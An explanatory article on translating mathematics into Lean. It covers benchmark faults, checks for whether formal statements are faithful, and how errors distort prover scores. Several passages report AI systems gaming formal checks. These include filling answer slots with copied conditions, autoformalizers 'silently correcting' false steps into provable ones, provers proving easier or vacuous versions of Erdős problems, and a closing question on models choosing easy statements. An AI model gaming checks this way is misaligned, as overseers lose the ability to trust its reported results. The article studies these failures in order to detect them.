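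The simplest fix is to write the correct answer into the statement, so that it ends in `= {-2, 2}`. One problem in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, asks for the number of pairs of polynomials that meet certain conditions. In the version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce, the Lean theorem already contains the answer, 2ⁿ⁺¹. This leaves no answer slot to exploit, but the solver no longer has to find the answer, which may have been the hard part. The theorem is also false if the answer written into it is wrong.

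Another fix keeps the slot and restricts what may go in it. Restricting the type isn't enough, because a solver asked for a natural number in a counting problem can still fill the slot with `ncard` of the set being counted, which is a natural number by definition. The checker has to inspect the expression and allow only numerals and a fixed list of operations, such as addition and powers. If the list is too short, the checker rejects correct answers. A 1981 olympiad problem defines a function f recursively and asks for f(4, 1981). The value is 3 less than a tower of 1984 twos, each the exponent of the one before, and is too large to write out in digits. The miniF2F version avoids this difficulty by asking for a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1), which is a different task.

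The checker can also compare the submitted answer with a hidden reference answer, in addition to checking the proof. The comparison should be strong enough to recognise that 2 + 2 and 4 are equal, but too weak to solve x² = 4 by itself, or it will accept the copied condition again. This method has the same difficulties of comparing answers described earlier, although a false accept is less likely because the solver also needs a valid proof. Where there are few problems, a person can read the answers instead, since they are much shorter than the proofs.

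### Why research-level mathematics is harder

Stating the extreme value theorem in Lean requires definitions of compact sets, continuous functions and real numbers, and Mathlib has them all. A theorem from a graduate textbook may depend on concepts that Mathlib lacks, each of which depends on others. Someone has to write the missing definitions in Lean before they can state the theorem.

*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and traced which concepts each one depends on. The longest chain of concepts behind an item averaged 30 steps overall, about 6 in books on set theory and logic, and about 50 in books on Lie algebras and quantum groups.

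The best system translated 9.8% of the theorems, exercises and examples correctly, and the best result on definitions was 16.7%. On about 700 items with the longest chains, the best system translated 2.6% correctly. Definitions already in Mathlib were translated correctly more often (27.9%) than those that weren't (16.8%), though models have probably seen Mathlib in training. Showing the model the text just before an item didn't improve the results.

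These figures probably understate what current systems can do. Patel and colleagues tested specialised autoformalizers and the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but none of the strongest general models. The best system on theorems was the specialised autoformalizer ReForm 8B, and only 19.0% of its statements compiled. On Zhang and colleagues' easier textbook statements, well over 90% of the newest models' translations compiled. The model that judged faithfulness was also unreliable, agreeing with human labels on only 75% to 80% of a test set.

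A new definition can compile and still be wrong, and a theorem about the wrongly defined object may even have a proof. Small error rates add up, as they do with the expected outputs in a test suite. If each of 20 new definitions has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. In practice the errors aren't independent, because one wrong definition affects every later definition and theorem that uses it.

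Two definitions that are interchangeable on paper must be proved equivalent in Lean before a result about one applies to the other. For example, ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, includes a theorem about *perfect* sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. Mathlib had no such concept when the benchmark appeared, so the original statement wrote the condition out in full. A later version uses the definition that Mathlib has since added.

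Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that researchers should aim to convert whole theories instead of single statements. They use Euclidean geometry to show the layers of a theory. The lowest layer contains points, basic relations such as two points lying on the same side of a line, and the axioms that govern them. Angles and triangles come next, then notation and helper theorems, and finally the theorems that people want to prove. The best method they cite translated 71.4% of the statements in the top layer, but people had written everything below it. As of April 2026, they knew of no method that attempted the lower layers and no benchmark for converting a whole theory.

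As evidence of the effort involved, Min and colleagues cite the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, which took 11 years. That figure includes the proof as well as the definitions, so it is a poor guide to how long the statement alone would take. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean, is a better example. Its participants had to formalize substantial parts of a new field, condensed mathematics, before they could state the theorem.

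AI has shortened some of this work. People took a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread, while a project that used AI formalized a stronger version in three weeks. But that project relied on complex analysis already in Mathlib. In projects like this, human experts also write a detailed plan, called a *blueprint*, that breaks the work into small definitions and lemmas for the model to translate one at a time.

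## Checking that a formal statement means what the problem means

No program can directly compare Lean with ordinary language, so people check faithfulness indirectly. A *miss* is an unfaithful statement that passes a check, and a *false alarm* is a faithful statement that the check flags. It makes sense to run the checks that take the least effort first and save the more laborious ones for the statements that pass.

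### Compiling

Compiling is the check that takes the least effort, and it catches faults such as invented names. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation that used a type called `IrratNum`, which Mathlib doesn't have.

The share of a system's translations that compile is a poor guide to how many are faithful. When Patel and colleagues tested specialised autoformalizers on their graduate textbooks, Kimina 7B had the highest compile rate, 27.3%, but a model judge rated only 8.4% of its compiled statements faithful. ReForm 8B's statements compiled less often, but the judge rated 48.4% of the compiled ones faithful, so ReForm produced about four times as many translations judged faithful as Kimina did.

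### Searching for counterexamples

If the original theorem is true, a formal statement that fails for a single value can't be faithful. A program that tries small values would find that the false version of the odd-numbers theorem fails at n = 1.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used numerical checks while formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online handbook of formulas. Their program turns a Lean theorem into calculations in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic, and compares the two sides of the formula at points it picks from the theorem's domain. If the formula describes only how a function behaves as a variable grows, the program checks a ratio or a rate instead.

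Mei and Douglas also ran this check on three existing collections of Lean statements. It flagged 173 statements, of which four were false alarms caused by mistakes in matching a project's own Lean definitions to mpmath functions.

The check also found errors in the sources. One textbook-style claim concerned the Taylor series of any function f that is smooth in the complex sense near the unit disk and isn't zero at 0. It said that some constant C satisfies

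|1 − (the first m + 1 terms of the series for f(z)/f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disk. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. The Lean statement was an exact translation, and every model judge in the study passed it. It was still useless for testing a prover, because the claim is false.

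Random points can miss an error that occurs at a single value. The statement `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` fails only at x = 0, so the points should always include 0, 1 and the edges of the domain. Testing points can't expose a statement that is true but too weak, such as the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers. The check also can't handle most definitions, limits or infinite sums. For some of these, a prover can try to prove the statement's negation instead, which takes longer.

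### Searching for contradictory assumptions

A prover can test for a vacuous statement by discarding the conclusion and trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. In the FormalMath problem about divisors, for example, it would only need to set n = 0 in the assumption. A failed search is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent, because deriving a contradiction may require a long proof.

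Mei and Douglas have a test that takes less work for theorems that already have a proof. They replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compile the proof again. A proof that still compiles never used the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the assumptions. They also flag any statement that one of Lean's simplest proof commands can prove.

Their motivating example is a formula for the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The handbook lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased along the list. Zeros far along the list lie close to the real axis, and a symmetry of the function produces matching zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0. So no list of all the zeros can start with the smallest real part. Because the assumptions contradicted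 each other, the theorem had a valid proof, and only the placeholder test caught the error.

This check is much noisier than the numerical one. It flagged 39 statements in the three collections, and 21 were false alarms. Two of the collections had no proofs, so only the test for very short proofs could run on them. That test can flag faithful theorems that are easy to prove.

### Proving equivalence with a trusted statement

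If a trusted Lean statement of the same theorem already exists, a program can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it by deriving each statement from the other. Researchers mainly use this method to compare translation systems on a benchmark, since anyone who has a trusted statement rarely needs another.

The proof search used to check equivalence has to be deliberately weak. The faithful version of the extreme value theorem and the trivial version with swapped quantifiers are both true, so a strong prover could prove either one from scratch without using the other. The check would then count the two as equivalent.

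Poiroux and colleagues therefore built a restricted test called BEq+. In each direction, it tries up to three things:

1. It tries to obtain one statement directly from the other, without help from other library theorems.
2. It matches the two conclusions and uses a few standard proof commands to derive the assumptions of one statement from those of the other.
3. It establishes the conclusion of one statement and tries to reach the other conclusion from there.

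On a set of 3,752 labelled translations, the first step alone recognised 30.9% of the correct ones. The full BEq+ procedure recognised 48.3%, so it wrongly rejects about half of correct translations. Its totals still track human evaluations closely, so it can rank systems even though a single failure is weak evidence that a translation is wrong. It also runs on ordinary processors without a language model, which let the researchers test up to 1,000 translations of each problem.

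The trusted reference statement can itself be wrong, and then a correct formalization may be marked wrong or an incorrect one marked right. Poiroux and colleagues found and corrected mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

### Translating back to ordinary language

A model can also translate the Lean statement back into English, so that a second model can compare the translation with the original problem. Mei and Douglas first remove all comments from the Lean code, because the translator might otherwise describe the comments instead of what the code means.

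In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested this kind of automated judge against human reviewers on miniF2F, the set of competition and school problems. They gave each of two specialised autoformalizers, Herald and Kimina, either one attempt per problem or up to 128.

| System | Attempts | Passed by the automated judge | Passed by human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
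| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the automated judge was stricter than the reviewers, and it must have rejected at least 29.5% of Kimina's statements that the reviewers passed. With 128 attempts, it passed almost everything, probably because a system with many attempts needs only one that the judge passes, even wrongly. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad translations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 128 bad translations is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. A judge that looks adequate on single translations can therefore be very misleading when used to filter many.

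The judge also missed a change in difficulty. Ospanov and colleagues made a stricter version of miniF2F that restores the original competition wording, including the multiple-choice options. With 128 attempts, Kimina's pass rate on this version was 75.4% according to the reviewers, while its pass rate according to the judge stayed at 98.4%.

Wang and colleagues point out that translating the formal statement back into English can hide an error. A model that translates the swapped-quantifier version of the extreme value theorem may recognise the theorem and write that f attains its maximum. The second model then compares two correct English sentences and finds no difference.

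### Formalizing twice

Two separate translations of the same problem are unlikely to contain the same typing mistake, so if a program can prove them equivalent, accidental errors are less likely. This check doesn't require a trusted statement. A version that needs less computation takes many translations and keeps the most common one.

Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o, now an old model, translate each ProofNet problem 50 times. They discarded the translations that didn't compile and chose one of the rest by how well it agreed with the others. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 45.1%, though part of the gain came from discarding the translations that didn't compile. They found that the samples often included a correct translation that the selection method didn't choose.

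Agreement can't reveal a mistake that both translations share. For example, two literal translations of the problem about 997 points would probably both leave out the condition that the points are different. Disagreement is often more useful because it shows a human reader where to look, though it can be a false alarm if the two versions mean the same thing but use definitions that are hard to connect.

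### Putting a second answer into the statement

If a problem has exactly one right answer, a faithful Lean statement of it should be provable with that answer and no other.

Suppose some children share 12 candies, and each gets 4. How many children are there? The answer is 3. A faithful statement and an unfaithful one might look like this:

```
theorem faithful (k : ℕ) (h : k * 4 = 12) : k = 3

theorem unfaithful : 3 ∣ 12
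```

The second statement means only that 3 divides 12, and omits the condition that each child gets 4 candies. Both statements can be proved with the correct answer, so those proofs don't reveal the error. Replacing 3 with 6 does reveal it, because the first statement becomes false (k · 4 = 12 only when k is 3) while the second is still true (12 = 6 · 2). The second statement can also be proved with 1, 2, 4 and 12, but not with 5.

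If a formal statement can be proved with two different answers, it is unfaithful, provided the problem has only one answer. The test doesn't require a model to judge meaning. It also catches vacuous statements, because contradictory assumptions allow a proof of every answer.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, ran this test on 626 problems from the MATH-500 set and American school competitions. They turned each statement into a template with a gap for the answer, and trained two small provers to choose from a list of candidate answers and write a proof. One proof could cover several answers, and training rewarded proofs that covered at least two. Lean then checked the proof with each answer the prover had chosen, up to two answers.

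Lin and colleagues tested three open-weight autoformalizers, whose parameters anyone can download. For each problem, the prover received the right answer and seven wrong ones, and made ten attempts. The test flagged 5.4% of the statements. Further experiments on the same statements brought the total to 225, or 6.1%. The team also screened statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, and flagged 1.8%. The 6.1% is not quite comparable with that figure because it includes the extra experiments.

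A translator that starts from a wrong answer might change the problem to fit that answer, which could make the template worse. To check this, each autoformalizer translated every problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The results showed no clear difference, so people can use the test without knowing the right answer.

Lin and colleagues gave the 225 flagged statements to two model judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both judged 187 of them unfaithful, and both judged 17 faithful. When told that two different answers had proofs, both judges changed their verdicts on all 17. That question was leading, but if a problem has only one answer, proofs of two different answers already show that the formal statement is unfaithful.

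The true share of unfaithful statements is almost certainly higher than the flagged share, for several reasons:

- The provers found a proof with any answer for only 46% of the open-weight systems' statements. The test can't flag the rest, which may include many false statements.
- The provers may fail to find the second proof. Their small size makes this more likely.
- The second answer has to be one that someone tries. If the wrong candidates for the candies problem were 5, 7 and 8, and the prover suggested no others, the unfaithful statement would pass.
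- A statement can be unfaithful and still have exactly one answer. For example, replacing 12 candies with 20 gives a different problem whose only answer is 5.

About 12% of the statements with at least one proof were flagged (5.4 out of 46). The share was highest for problems from the AIME, the hardest competition in the set.

### Altering the problem until it is false

The two-answers test changes the Lean statement. One can instead change the English text so that a true claim becomes false, and translate the false version. A faithful translation would also be false, so if the translation can be proved, the translator has repaired the error without being asked. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *silent correction*.

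This failure matters most when people use Lean to check a model's reasoning. Each step becomes a small theorem, and a step that has no proof is suspect. If the translator silently corrected bad steps, the corrected versions would have valid proofs, so the checker would pass wrong solutions.

In one of their examples, a step starts from the equation 3ˣ = 5, and changing the number 45 later in the step to 51 makes the step false. The Kimina autoformalizer correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step, but it made x a natural number when it translated the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version of the false step was vacuously true and could be proved.

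Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had labelled error-free. A language model altered each step to make it false, and eight systems translated both versions. A prover then tried to prove each translation or its negation. A proof of an altered step's translation is a sign that the translation is unfaithful, since the altered step was meant to be false. A disproof of an original step's translation is also such a sign, since the original step was true.

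The four specialised autoformalizers often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. The four general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) had much lower rates. The researchers suspect that the specialised models learned to produce provable statements because their training favoured correct Lean, and they recommend including false claims in the training data.

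The method depends on the altered steps being false. Three model judges rated 97.8% of them false, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments on 95.9% of a sample of 219 steps. Altering the steps with simple text rules, such as changing the last number, gave similar results for three of the specialised systems. But Goedel's rate of silent corrections rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder datasets, perhaps because the cruder errors were easier to detect and repair.

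A low failure rate doesn't establish that a translator is faithful. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that turns every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1. It would pass the test perfectly but lose almost all the content. The test also measures a translator's overall behavior, not the quality of any one statement. If both versions of a step have proofs, the translation of the altered version is unfaithful, but the translation of the original may be faithful.

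### Asking a model to judge

The most common check is to ask a language model whether the formal statement is faithful to the problem, because this takes one model call per statement and applies to any kind of mathematics. The measured accuracy of this check depends heavily on the test.

Wang and colleagues trained a judge, FormalRx-8B, on formal statements into which another model had injected errors. They tested it on 7,030 new pairs of problem and formal statement made in the same way. It flagged 84% of the wrong statements, and 93% of its flags were right, which implies that it also flagged nearly a fifth of the correct statements. Its F1 score, which combines the first two figures, was 0.88. A judge that flagged everything would have scored about 0.86, because about three quarters of the test statements were wrong.

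It did much worse on errors that arose naturally. Its F1 score was 0.60 on ConsistencyCheck, a set of human-labelled translations, and 0.50 on EPLA, another such set. On ConsistencyCheck it caught 65% of the wrong statements, but only 55% of the statements it flagged were wrong. General models did better on that set, and GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 score, at 0.74. Wang and colleagues warn that EPLA's reference data contains errors and that F1 scores shift with the proportion of wrong statements.

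Harder mathematics also lowers accuracy. Patel and colleagues had people label 200 compiled translations from their graduate textbooks, with a roughly even mix of faithful and unfaithful ones.

| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | Graduate definitions | Graduate theorems and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 81.7% | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| CriticLean 32B | 82.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

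The smaller CriticLean, a model trained for this task, did little better than chance on the graduate theorems. GPT-5.2 had an advantage because its prompt included examples from the same textbooks.

Newer models give better verdicts but often miss some of the errors in a statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark of 460 pairs of English and Lean statements with the relevant textbook context. Experts linked each phrase of the English to the matching Lean code, or marked it as having no counterpart, and labelled each link faithful or unfaithful. A model has to do the same, and the whole statement is judged unfaithful if the model labels any link unfaithful.

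GPT-6 Astra's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1% with this method, but the model found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It found only one defect in 68% of the statements with exactly two. Most of the defects it missed were in places where it made no link, and it was especially likely to miss defects that depended on the textbook context.

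One defect is enough reason to discard a statement, so the high accuracy is what matters for that decision. But someone repairing a statement has to check it again after fixing the reported defect, and any remaining defect may be one that the judge tends to miss. Repeating the same check doesn't fully solve this. Even after three attempts, the eight models in the study had missed nearly two thirds of the defects on average.

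Some statements can't be judged without context. If a textbook states early on that every vector space is over the real or complex numbers, later theorems won't repeat it. Feng and colleagues withheld such context from 85 pairs, so that the right response was "undecidable". Astra gave that response 28.2% of the time and otherwise chose a reading and gave a definite verdict. With the context restored, it judged at least 96.9% of the same pairs correctly. A judge should therefore receive the source's earlier definitions and conventions as well as the original sentence.

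A model can also miss more errors when it checks several statements in one prompt. On the handbook formulas, GPT-5.5 missed 28 of 289 unfaithful statements when Mei and Douglas sent one pair per prompt, and 45 when they sent 16.

### Combining a judge with mechanical checks

Mei and Douglas combined four checks: GPT-5.5's direct verdict, a translation back into English, the numerical check and the check for vacuous statements. They held back any statement that at least one check flagged. They compared this combination with the direct verdict alone on three labelled sets.

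| Set | Unfaithful statements missed: all checks | Unfaithful statements missed: GPT-5.5 alone | "Correct" statements flagged: all checks | "Correct" statements flagged: GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook formulas | 1.7% | 9.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Textbook statements from *Beyond Compilation* | 2.8% | 9.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 6.9% | 12.7% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combination missed far fewer errors but raised many more alarms, as expected, because a flag from any one check is enough. The handbook set favours the combination because Mei and Douglas built the set partly from errors they came across while developing the checks.

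Experts reviewed the alarms on statements labeled "correct" in the textbook set and found 61 statements with real defects and 35 false alarms. In 43 of the 61, the fault was in the English source. The label "correct" can therefore be a poor standard for measuring a check, and published false-alarm rates may be too high.

### Expert review

A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean can notice things that no automatic check looks for, such as a definition that is technically right but not the one the author meant. Researchers also measure the other checks against expert review. Expert review takes far more work, though. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating FaithAlign and a smaller companion set of 146 pairs, or roughly two hours per pair. That included linking every phrase and collecting the context, so a simple verdict would take less time.

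To save experts' time, Mei and Douglas have agents fix simple problems, such as a missing condition or a wrong sign, and rerun the checks. People handle the difficult cases, and only a person can approve a statement that has failed a check, which can happen when the handbook has a misprint. Mei and Douglas formalized about 1,000 entries this way in two person-months.

Experts make mistakes too, often about conventions that a textbook states many pages earlier. For example, Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's Lean version of one exercise covered only the complex numbers. The experts who made ProofNet accepted this version, and other experts later judged it unfaithful and corrected it.

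Such errors also occur in research projects. Mei and Douglas ran their checks on 617 pairs of English and Lean statements from six projects in which mathematicians were formalizing modern research. Expert review confirmed 205 defects, 184 in the translation and 21 in the English source. Some mismatches may be harmless to the projects if the Lean statement is the one the mathematicians wanted and the English description is out of date.

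In a dataset of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading research journal, AI audits also found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had already reviewed. It is therefore worth running the automatic checks again after expert review and asking a second expert to look at whatever the checks flag.

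## How conversion errors change measured results

An unfaithful statement can make a prover's score too high or too low. Researchers have measured both effects by correcting benchmarks and rerunning the same models.

### Translating and proving on miniF2F

By 2025, developers had reported that the best autoformalizer translated about 97% of miniF2F's problems correctly, and that Kimina Prover, a theorem-proving model, proved 70.8% of the benchmark's Lean statements. If the two steps were independent, a system that did both would solve about 69% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues built a system that translated each English problem into Lean and then tried to prove the result. It scored 34.8%, counting only proofs of theorems that matched the original competition problems.

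Neither published figure measured what the combined system had to do. The 97% came from the kind of automated judge discussed in the previous section, but people who knew Lean accepted only about 66% of the translations. The 70.8% was the prover's score on miniF2F's own Lean statements, many of which were easier than the original problems, so a faithful translation often gave the prover a harder theorem to prove.

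Ospanov and colleagues then corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements, along with the faulty English ones, and ran the models again. These are the results for the 244 problems in the test half, with the Kimina autoformalizer as translator and Goedel-V2, a stronger prover than Kimina's:

| What earns credit | Original miniF2F | Corrected version | Corrected version with competition wording |
|---|---|---|---|
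| Prover alone: a proof of the benchmark's Lean statement | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| Translator and prover: any proof that Lean accepts | 77.5% | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| Translator and prover: only a proof of the original problem | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, the combined system lost 28.3 points, or 69 proofs, when each proof had to match the original problem. Mistranslation can explain at most about 23 of these, because human reviewers judged 90.6% of the translations faithful to miniF2F's English text. The rest probably came from the English text itself, which sometimes left out part of the competition problem. In those cases, the translator faithfully translated a simplified problem, and the prover proved it.

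The corrected benchmark has complete English text, and each Lean statement matches it. The combined system's score rose by 20.5 points because most of its proofs now addressed the right problem. The prover alone scored 7.8 points lower because many of the theorems were now harder.

Correcting the benchmark raised Goedel-V2's score from 49.2% to 69.7%, the best result on the corrected version, and a smaller Kimina prover's score from 35.2% to 58.6%. Comparing 35% with 70% overstates the effect of the correction because the two figures come from different provers. Newer models translate more accurately than the ones in this test.

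Provers also prove the wrong theorem outside miniF2F. A GitHub post by igorrivin (2026), *From 67% to 97%*, describes a test of Harmonic's Lean prover, Aristotle, on 823 problems from an analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Lean accepted a proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the statements were right. One problem asks for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved that there is a way but not that there is only one. The post also promotes a competing pipeline, with a reported accuracy of 97.4%, so its comparison isn't neutral.

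### How each fault moves a score

Unprovable statements lower every prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable problems from four datasets, corrected them by hand and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but after correction DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

A formal statement that is too weak can raise a prover's measured score. Ospanov and colleagues identified 36 problems in one half of miniF2F whose Lean versions were much easier than the originals. Goedel-V2 proved 31 of them as written, but only 19 after the statements were corrected to match the original difficulty.

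A benchmark can have both faults, as SWE-bench's tests do, and they can partly cancel. Suppose a tenth of the statements are false, another tenth are trivial, and both faults are equally common among easy and hard problems. A prover that could solve half of the intended problems loses 5 points on the false statements and gains 5 on the trivial ones, so it still scores 50%. But a prover that could solve 90% scores 82%, and one that could solve 10% scores 18%. The average score may look right even though the benchmark understates the difference between weak and strong provers.

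The same faults affect tests of translators, when the checker compares each translation with the benchmark's own Lean statement.

| Fault in the benchmark's statement | Effect on a prover's score | Effect on a translator's score |
|---|---|---|
| False | lowers it, because no proof exists | lowers it, because a faithful translation doesn't match |
| Too weak, or vacuous | raises it, because the proof is easier | lowers it for faithful translations, but raises it for those with the same fault |
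| Too strong but true | lowers it, because the proof is harder | lowers it for faithful translations, but raises it for those with the same fault |

The effect of a conversion error on provers' scores also depends on the benchmark's rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a benchmark of 68 open problems that accepts either a proof or a disproof. On such a benchmark, a mistake that makes the Lean version of a true conjecture false could let solvers earn an easy point by disproving that version.

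### How common the faults are

*Ground False*, a 2026 audit, reports that 204 of 367 ProofNet statements (56%) were unfaithful to their sources, including 104 that were false. False statements can't be proved, so no prover could score above about 72% on this set. Two provers that could prove 60% and 80% of the provable statements would score about 43% and 57%, which narrows the gap between them from 20 points to 14.

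The 56% is higher than the 31.8% of reference statements that Poiroux and colleagues corrected in ProofNet. Part of the difference may come from how strict the reviewers were, since people often disagree about whether a statement is faithful and have less room to disagree about whether it is false.

*Ground False* applied the same procedure (Lean checks, a model judge and human review) to six other benchmarks. The share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0% across them, which the paper attributes mainly to how carefully each benchmark was built.

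Fully automatic checks find far fewer faults. Only 398 of the 4,833 findings from Ammanamanchi and colleagues' program came with a proof. Most of the others were warnings about Lean's arithmetic conventions, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction in the natural numbers. The program issues a warning when it can't prove that the statement rules out the problematic case. Some warnings are false alarms because the statement contains the needed condition in a form that the program doesn't recognise. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings removed 35% of them without removing any confirmed fault.

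The 4,833 findings are therefore possible errors that still need checking, and the 398 certified faults are almost certainly an undercount. In the original version of ProofNet, the program certified only five faults, while *Ground False* reports 104 false statements. The two audits may have used somewhat different versions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. More than half of the 398 certified faults are in ProverBench, where the program flagged 199 uses of axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof.

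Correcting a benchmark causes another problem, because the old and new versions stay in use together. At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, papers often don't specify which one they used. Goedel-V2 scored 82.0% on the original test problems and 72.5% on the version with competition wording, so the choice of version can change a score by almost ten points. Published scores should include the version of the benchmark as well as the versions of Lean and Mathlib.

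### Stating research theorems and open problems

Errors also get into statements that specialists write by hand. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing and reviewing Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 recent papers. Besides the 11 mistakes mentioned in the previous section, AI audits found seven published theorems that were false because they lacked an assumption. One of these bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails.

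Most of these omissions were trivial, and specialists would fill them in without noticing, but a prover has to work with the statement as written. If Browning and colleagues hadn't added the missing assumptions, no system could have proved more than 43 of the 50. As of 2 October 2026, people had submitted accepted proofs for 40.

Formal statements of open problems are harder to check because there is no known proof to compare them with. Browning and colleagues report that Formal Conjectures, a library of mostly open problems stated in Lean, contained 3,604 statements on the same date, and that its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalized statements, or about one for every seven statements. This ratio isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and some errors remain undiscovered.

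A surprisingly easy proof is often a sign of a mistake. Several examples come from the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website. Erdős was sometimes unclear, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem.

**Problem 124.** In November 2025, Aristotle found a proof of this problem in Lean. In a discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom replied that it was a correct version of a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997. The proof appeared to settle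 nothing about the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant to ask the harder version in 1997 too and had miswritten it. He compared the easier version to a competition problem in difficulty.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this case a misformalization, but by Bloom's account the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997. Finding the fault therefore required comparing Erdős's papers with each other, not just checking the Lean code against that text.

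The Lean statement of Problem 480 mistakenly required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. The mathematician John Baez wrote that Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on this mistake. Careful comparison with the source could have caught the error.

Erdős Problem 728 asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Without further conditions, there are easy answers. If b = n, for example, both products equal a!·n!, so the condition holds and the gap is a, which can be any number. Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some positive ε excludes such answers.

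People on the website settled on a version in the spirit of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version on 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Aristotle produced the Lean proof. The theorem states that, for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n.

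Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao was a little more cautious, writing that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously" after feedback on an initial attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. Tao later added that the methods of an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance also solve it. He thought the AI solution came first partly because the original problem was poorly worded and allowed trivial solutions.

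One way to avoid accidentally easy versions of a problem is to prevent the prover from writing or changing the formal statement. For problem 367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle for the Lean proof but wrote the final statement himself to guard against exploits, according to Tao, quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that converts whole research papers into Lean and takes the target theorems from a separate file.

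*LeanMarathon* also cites a Google DeepMind review of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems, which found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". It argues that a complete Lean proof closes the gap between candidate and correct solutions, but problems 124 and 480 also had complete Lean proofs.

In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on all of Formal Conjectures and reporting successes, failures and newly discovered misformalizations. Reporting misformalizations separately would exclude from the success rate any proofs that are easy only because of a formalization error. It would also credit the prover for exposing the error.

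### When one model writes both the statement and the proof

A model that writes its own statement could choose one that is easy to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether this happens in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, using 303 logic problems, each with several premises and a conclusion in English. The solver has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is uncertain.

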